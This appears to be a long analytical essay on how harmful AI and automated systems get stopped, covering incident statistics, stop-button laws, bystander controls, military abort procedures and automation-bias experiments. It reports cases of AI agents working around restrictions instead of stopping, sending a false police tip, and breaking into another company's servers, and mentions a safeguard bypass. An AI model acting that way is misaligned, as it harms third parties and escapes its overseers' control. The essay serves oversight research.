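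Anthropic (2026) disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was sensible, but it came two months after the tip was sent. A detective who took the tip seriously could have questioned the wrong person in that time.

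The spam label protected the police much as Hugging Face's defences protected its servers. Neither recipient needed to know that an AI agent was responsible. That is reassuring for recipients with good filters, but people without them would depend on the operator noticing.

Researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers, rather like number plates. Perez also cites a proposal for separate communication channels for agents, which a provider could shut down without cutting off human users. Both ideas would help a victim find the right company quickly. They would work less well for agents that have left the channels meant for them, as OpenAI's had.

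Even when the victims and the companies find each other, they may have no duty to cooperate. Starting in 2008, antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez found no law that requires the firms behind an AI agent to help each other stop it.

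### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often somebody stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. For each incident, they read a summary and up to eight reports.

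The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled their disagreements by rules set in advance and decided the cases with physical harm or autonomous systems himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80 per cent. The other 241 ended in five ways.

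| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

A built-in kill switch was thus the least common way to stop a harmful system. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist messages. In 2021, the California DMV suspended the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, another robotaxi company.

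In 340 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, somebody could have. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but nobody had set up a way to do it. Perez asked whether legal authority or technical means was missing, and the answer depended heavily on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
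|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational, such as false or defamatory content | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| All | 632 | 80% | 20% |

Authority was the missing element in only 14 per cent of cases involving systems that act over several steps with little supervision, such as driverless cars and patrolling robots. So a mayor who gained the legal power to stop every robot in town would still need a way to stop them. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall, then resumed its patrol once its path was clear. Perez judged that the missing element was technology that could recognise the danger in time.

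This pattern for machines is plausible, but it rests on only a few dozen cases. Only 35 of the 632 incidents involved such systems, and six of the 30 with missing technical means were software agents. Of the 51 physical harms in which the means were missing, 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

More autonomous systems were also more likely to be stopped, at 32 per cent against 18 per cent for the least autonomous. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of such machines or because the machines are more dangerous. The classification of autonomy was also among the least reliable in his study.

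The database consists mainly of things that went wrong, and a stop that quietly prevents harm is unlikely to make the news, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't mean that four out of five attempts to stop an AI system fail. Half the incidents date from 2024 or later, and deepfakes and other highly visible harms are probably overrepresented.

The classifications are also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. He also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly for difficulty, and changed five.

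His line between a stop and a later withdrawal is also unclear. He doesn't count the mall taking its robots off patrol within days, because the harm was already complete. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after a car had killed a pedestrian. Counting every such withdrawal would add stops that came too late to help the victim.

The split between missing authority and missing means also depends on how informational harms are classified. Perez treats the spread of deepfakes as a legal gap, arguing that the main things missing are a duty to remove them and a remedy that works across borders. A reader could reasonably object that nobody can reliably screen them out beforehand. If every informational harm in the table moved from missing authority to missing means, the overall share for authority would fall from 80 to 43 per cent. Even this extreme correction would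 not change the finding about physical harms, which matters most for cars, robots and weapons.

### A stop button that no authority may press

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button by law. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign people to oversee it. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

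The overseer is an insider, appointed by the organisation that uses the system. Suppose a hospital's software starts sending urgent patients to the back of the queue, and a patient's daughter notices. She can tell a nurse, or complain to the national authority, which has to take the complaint into account. Neither she nor the authority has the right to press the stop button. The authority can order the maker to correct or withdraw the system, but the Act gives the maker up to 15 working days to comply. Companies may take up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, or ten if somebody has died.

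Of the forty laws and policies in Perez's survey, only seven contain any binding requirement to stop. Three of those, the EU's Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. The other four suspend a service or revoke a licence. The survey leaves out vehicle codes and other rules for older activities, including California's 30-second rule, so it probably somewhat understates what the law requires.

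South Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Those who receive the order must comply unless they have a good reason not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because so many agencies hold the power and none is set up to use it. Vietnam's law is clearer about who must act. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

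American states have mostly relied on reporting requirements. California requires AI developers to tell an authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Neither law specifies what the authority should do next or gives it the power to halt the model. A public safety agency could therefore learn of the danger within a day and still have to ask the company to halt the model.

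In June 2026 the federal government did force a company to stop, using export-control law, which was meant for something else. The Commerce Department issued an order barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, citing a known way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored them in stages by 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method. The government had both authority and leverage, but its order was so blunt that it also cut off American users it wasn't meant to reach.

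Perez argues that AI law has largely excluded bystanders as a source of knowledge. Railway passengers can pull an alarm without understanding signalling, but under nearly all the instruments he surveyed, a decision to stop a system depends on what the company knows and chooses to report. Cruise's early accounts to regulators show how badly relying on company reports can fail.

### Who should be allowed to press it

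Perez would require physical equipment run by an AI agent to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop without a password. A child in a kitchen or a stranger in the street could then act in seconds. The control would at least give people the chance to intervene, though they don't always use such controls, as the death on the escalator near Boston showed.

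A driverless taxi is a harder case than an oven. An outside button could keep a stationary car from moving while somebody lay beneath it, although in the Cruise collision even a person standing next to the car would have had only moments to press it. But a robber could use the button to trap a passenger, and pranksters could use it to block a street. The button should therefore probably hold the car only briefly and connect the person who pressed it to the company's staff, who could check the cameras and decide whether to extend the hold.

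The delays caused by pranks might be tolerable. Waymo provides about half a million rides a week. If one in a thousand were held up for two minutes, passengers would lose about 17 hours a week in total. Many people would accept that to prevent even one death a year. The total could grow quickly if many people began stopping robotaxis for fun, and a fine might then help. London's transport byelaws make it an offence to set off an emergency system without reasonable cause. But a fine works only if somebody can identify the culprit, which is easier with a car that has cameras than with an escalator button that hundreds of people pass.

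Calls from a distance need more checking, because the caller may not be near the car. Even if only five in every hundred calls reporting a person under a car are genuine, keeping the car stopped does less harm on average than letting it move, as long as moving it onto a real victim is more than 19 times as bad as stopping it needlessly. It plainly is, so the company should hold the car first and check afterwards. The voice device on California's cars makes the check easy, since remote staff can often see whoever is speaking.

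A forged order to clear a whole district of driverless cars could strand hundreds of passengers or let someone empty the streets for their own purposes. California reserves these orders for local emergency officials, and the companies need a reliable way to confirm that an order comes from one. Orders that can stop more machines should require more proof of identity, as long as the check doesn't use up the time the order was meant to save.

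Physical presence can't help a software agent verify who is giving it an order, because everyone contacts it through a screen. An agent that obeys any plausible request to stop is also likely to obey a plausible request to hand over its files. Perez therefore wants separate software, which the agent can't alter, to check who is giving a stop order and carry it out. Most outsiders need a phone number that somebody answers more than they need the right to order a stop. California gives firefighters that right against robotaxi companies, but Hugging Face had no equivalent when OpenAI's agents broke in.

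Like Besanson, Perez would hold some irreversible actions for a set period. For example, a company could queue an agent's messages before sending them. This might have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but only if someone had been reading the queue, and Anthropic took two months to find the tip after it was sent.

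## How training and procedures change the response

A firefighter's call to a robotaxi company, or a soldier's call to a drone operator, helps only if the person who answers knows what to do. Training can help people notice an error, judge it, decide to act and reach the right person more quickly. It can't slow a missile, restore a dead radio link or give an operator information that nobody has sent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes a similar point, that human intervention offers little protection when people detect a problem too late or lack the information, time or authority to deal with it.

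The case of the munition that turned towards the wrong building 60 seconds before impact shows roughly how much training could achieve if we assume, generously, that it halves the time people take at every stage.

| Crew and route | Noticing and reporting | Three relays | Signal and turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, through the chain of command | 25 seconds | 60 seconds | 7 seconds | 92 seconds |
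| Trained, through the chain of command | 12.5 seconds | 30 seconds | 7 seconds | 49.5 seconds |
| Untrained, with a direct line | 25 seconds | None | 7 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Trained, with a direct line | 12.5 seconds | None | 7 seconds | 19.5 seconds |

With training alone, the order would arrive with about ten seconds to spare. If relay times vary as much as in the earlier example, the trained crew would succeed about 77 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent. An untrained crew with a direct line would still do better, so a commander who can provide only one of the two should usually start with the line. If the error appeared 15 seconds before impact, neither would be enough.

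### Experiments on trusting the machine

Reacting quickly doesn't help a crew that believes an incorrect display. Besides this mistake, known as automation bias, people are prone to the opposite one, *algorithm aversion*, in which they reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

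People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers trust AI more. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong.

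The study compared people who already differed and didn't train anyone in AI, so it can't show what a course would do. There is also little data at the far end of the curve, since only 25 participants answered both questions in the AI quiz correctly. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, either. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given them 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice.

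Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias could therefore be effective.

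The experiment doesn't prove that training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians, though that is a reasonable hope. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against 52 per cent, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were no better at using good advice. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though some of those people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

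The more serious gap for anyone who has to stop a weapon is that the experiment didn't test whether people act when the machine gives no warning. It tested only whether they follow a bad recommendation. The brigade's drone operator gets no warning and sees a map symbol that looks about right.

People seem to defer much more when they can't check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people sets of eight pictures, each marked as containing enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. They then showed one picture again without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54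 per cent, little better than chance. The task didn't imitate real targeting, but participants had only their memory to weigh against a robot's confident advice.

Military personnel sometimes show the opposite tendency. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting aid. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would do heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information removed the difference, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.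 Greater willingness to approve strikes is an improvement only if the targets are sound.

An Australian experiment found that labels of the kind an AI would add made no significant difference to cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed 81 cadets filmed scenes with correct labels, wrong labels or none. The labels still made no significant difference when the researchers darkened and blurred the film for a second group. In one set of clips, the person held either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. With clear film and a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent for the rifle but only 32 per cent for the camera, and a correct label didn't significantly help. With so few cadets, the experiment could easily have missed a modest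 effect, but the camera result suggests that people may also ignore correct labels.

Advice still seems to sway people after they have worked with the adviser for months. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American cadets spent three months with either a robot or a human assistant and then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. Thirty (48 per cent) changed their answer after the assistant's advice, at almost the same rate for robot and human. The assistant then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway.

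These results favour teaching people to check specific outputs over teaching them to be generally trusting or suspicious. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify a machine's output independently. In the brigade, that would mean training the operator to compare the target photograph with the roof the drone has matched to it.

### Twenty seconds per target

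Critics of AI-assisted targeting say that human review can become a formality. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended targets in Gaza. Citing interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, he reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on a recommendation before approving it.

The Israel Defense Forces called the report's figures "baseless in fact", according to The Cove. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said such systems help human analysts rather than replace them. According to an article in the law journal JUSTICE, the army's procedures include safeguards and promote critical use of the system. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the way the army used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders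 would accept.

The experiment with Israeli personnel doesn't settle the dispute, because an officer who has approved hundreds of the machine's recommendations under pressure may behave differently from the study's participants, who were wary of it. The Cove's article argues that the army's safeguards aren't documented well enough for outsiders to review, even if the army's account is right.

American commanders also stress that people decide. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and describes how an Army corps used the Maven targeting system to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Cooper's statement doesn't specify how long a person will have to make each decision.

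The length of a review depends largely on how many targets arrive and how many people review them. Shereshevsky imagines an AI system that produces fifty targets a day, where human analysts might have found a hundred in a year. Reviewing fifty targets for half an hour each would take 25 hours of work a day, while 20 seconds each would take 17 minutes. An army that assigns one reviewer to fifty targets a day forces him to keep each review short, however well it trains him. Review time also matters for stopping an attack, because the easiest way to stop one is to reject the target before launch.

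### Stops that nobody uses

People also fail to stop things when they have enough time and a working control. Airline pilots, for example, abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height, and the crew should then *go around*, which means climbing away to try again.

The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that studies aviation accidents, found that many pilots considered the criteria unrealistic and believed they could still correct the approach. Crews who continued tended to discuss the risk less, and managers often did little about violations. The foundation recommended criteria that pilots would accept, fixed heights at which crews call out whether the approach is stable, and a promise not to punish anyone for going around. It also wanted airlines to monitor compliance and have pilots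 practise go-arounds more, because a badly flown one is dangerous too.

Experience probably makes crews even less likely to follow the rule. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, and each safe landing seems to confirm that the crew was right to continue. A drone operator whose doubts usually turn out to be unfounded could likewise learn to continue despite them.

The riders who passed Steven McCluskey on the escalator in Somerville in February 2026 had no such experience to mislead them. According to news reports cited by Perez, two of them briefly pulled at him and moved on, and nobody called for help for about twenty minutes. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator. Some riders were evidently willing to help but didn't use the stop button. Perez also cites research on security-camera footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine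 out of ten public conflicts. That makes general indifference a less likely explanation, though a fight is easier to recognise than a man being strangled by his shirt.

A stop on a Boston escalator took about two minutes in July, after a public campaign. The campaign may have helped, but two cases are weak evidence. Even if the campaign had changed nothing, the second stop would have been faster than the first about half the time. The February case drew attention because it was extreme, and almost any later stop would look quick beside it. The time of day, the number of riders and how obvious the danger was could all have mattered more than the campaign. Better evidence would come from timing every emergency stop at stations with and without the campaign, before and after it began.

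### Seventy-seven minutes in Uvalde

On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Under American police doctrine since the 1999 Columbine school shooting, the first officers at such an attack are supposed to go straight for the gunman without waiting for a specialist team. Officers entered the school within minutes, approached the classrooms, came under fire and fell back. Police went in and killed him 77 minutes after the first officers arrived.

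The U.S. Department of Justice concluded in its January 2024 review that the most serious failure was treating the gunman as a barricaded suspect, someone the police can contain and wait out. The school district's police chief was in command in practice, but he had left his radios behind and set up no command post. He held officers back while others evacuated nearby classrooms and searched for keys. Senior officers from other agencies arrived but did not take over or establish who was in charge.

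Training was part of the problem. Some local officers had taken a course that wrongly taught that an active shooting could turn into a barricade or hostage situation, and the agencies had trained together too little. Radios also worked badly inside the building, and not everyone heard that a child had phoned from one of the classrooms. After the gunman fired again at 12:21, nearly half an hour passed before officers went in.

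Every officer in the corridor already had the authority to act, and no message had to travel far. But when a chief arrived and waited, the officers seem to have taken this as an unspoken instruction to hold, which replaced the instruction to go in. Delegated stop authority could fail in the same way. Even if the brigade's operator is allowed to abort on his own judgement, he may wait for a colonel standing behind him to speak.

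The comparison has limits. The officers in Uvalde risked their lives by acting, while a drone operator who presses an abort key does not. The officers also had to start an attack, and doctrine may reasonably require more certainty for that than for stopping one.

### Procedures a unit could adopt

Most of the evidence for better procedures comes from accidents, so it shows more clearly how attempts to stop a system fail than how well any remedy works. It supports five measures, all of which the brigade could have adopted before launching its drone.

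The procedure should name one person who has a duty to stop the drone, and a deputy who takes over if that person is absent or doesn't act. The named person should be the operator whenever possible, because he already has the key. Anyone who sees a problem should still be able to call for an abort. In Uvalde, hundreds of officers had the power to act, but none clearly had the duty to make sure someone did. At Kunduz, the investigation never identified an officer responsible for calling off the gunship, and retraining thousands of people afterwards did not by itself give anyone that responsibility.

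The second measure is a direct line from the people who can see the target to the operator. The calculated delays strongly support it, as does the evidence from 11 September 2001, when the military's longest warning came from controllers who bypassed the official route. The line has to be on a channel the sergeant can use, and someone has to test it before launch.

Standard abort words would help because people under pressure misread polite questions and vague orders. The headquarters at Kunduz asked the gunship what it was hitting but never said "cease fire", and a Patriot launcher fired after an officer ordered crews to bring their launchers "to ready". Automation may make plain speech even more necessary. In a study described by Modern War Institute, flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often and talked to each other less than crews with a paper checklist.

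The Cove's article proposes a scripted exchange before an attack. The operator states the AI's recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the data source, and the commander acknowledges each item aloud. The article also suggests that riskier strikes need a second person's approval within a time limit. It offers no evidence that either procedure works. A second approval makes sense for starting an attack, but requiring one for an abort would bring back the delay that the direct line removes.

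The fourth measure is to set a default action for when nobody answers. The brigade's drone should break off its attack, since sparing an ammunition store for another hour does little harm. A written rule may not be enough. The operator who shot down Flight 752 was supposed to get approval before firing, but by Iran's account he fired when his call went unanswered. The weapon itself should therefore enforce the default where it can. A ship under missile attack needs a different default. Any default that depends on a radio link also gives an enemy a reason to jam that link.

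Finally, units should hold timed drills without warning that, unlike the Patriot crews' rote drills, make operators question what the screen shows. During an ordinary exercise, an instructor could put a wrong building on an operator's display and measure the time from when the error first becomes visible until the drone confirms that it has turned away. Starting the drill with a call of "abort" would leave out noticing the error, which is the hardest part.

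According to a research review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. This is an indirect reason to include faults in drills. Occasional faults might keep operators alert, although frequent ones could teach them to distrust a good machine.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a unit can stop a drone in time. If it succeeds in all of twenty drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It would need 59 successes in a row to show that it fails less than 5 per cent of the time. Crews and software also change. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that systems that keep learning need additional training so that operators' understanding keeps up. A drill record from before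 a major update may be a poor guide to whether the crew can stop the current weapon in time.

### Who takes the blame

Better training could expose the person at the controls to more blame when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who is blamed for such a failure despite having had little control over the system. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

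The objection is strong because an inquiry can use an operator's training certificate as evidence that the operator should have known better. The recommendation to reprimand the Patriot tactical director arguably put him in a moral crumple zone, since the launchers' settings had turned his order to prepare into an order to fire. Detailed checklists carry the same danger. In The Cove's hypothetical scenario, a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise on a strike, and the proposed script has five questions for him, which leaves six seconds for each. His answers would create a record of careful review whether or not he had time to think.

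Dropping the training wouldn't solve this, since an untrained operator can be blamed just as easily and is less likely to prevent the harm. Armed forces could instead judge an operator by what he could have done. An inquiry would first establish whether he had the information, a working link, the authority and enough time, and would blame him only if he had all four. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if senior officers write standing orders telling soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are at fault.

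Timed drills can protect operators from blame if the unit records the failures and lets investigators see them. If trained crews missed the deadline in eight drills out of ten, investigators should ask why a commander launched the weapon before they ask why the operator failed to stop it.
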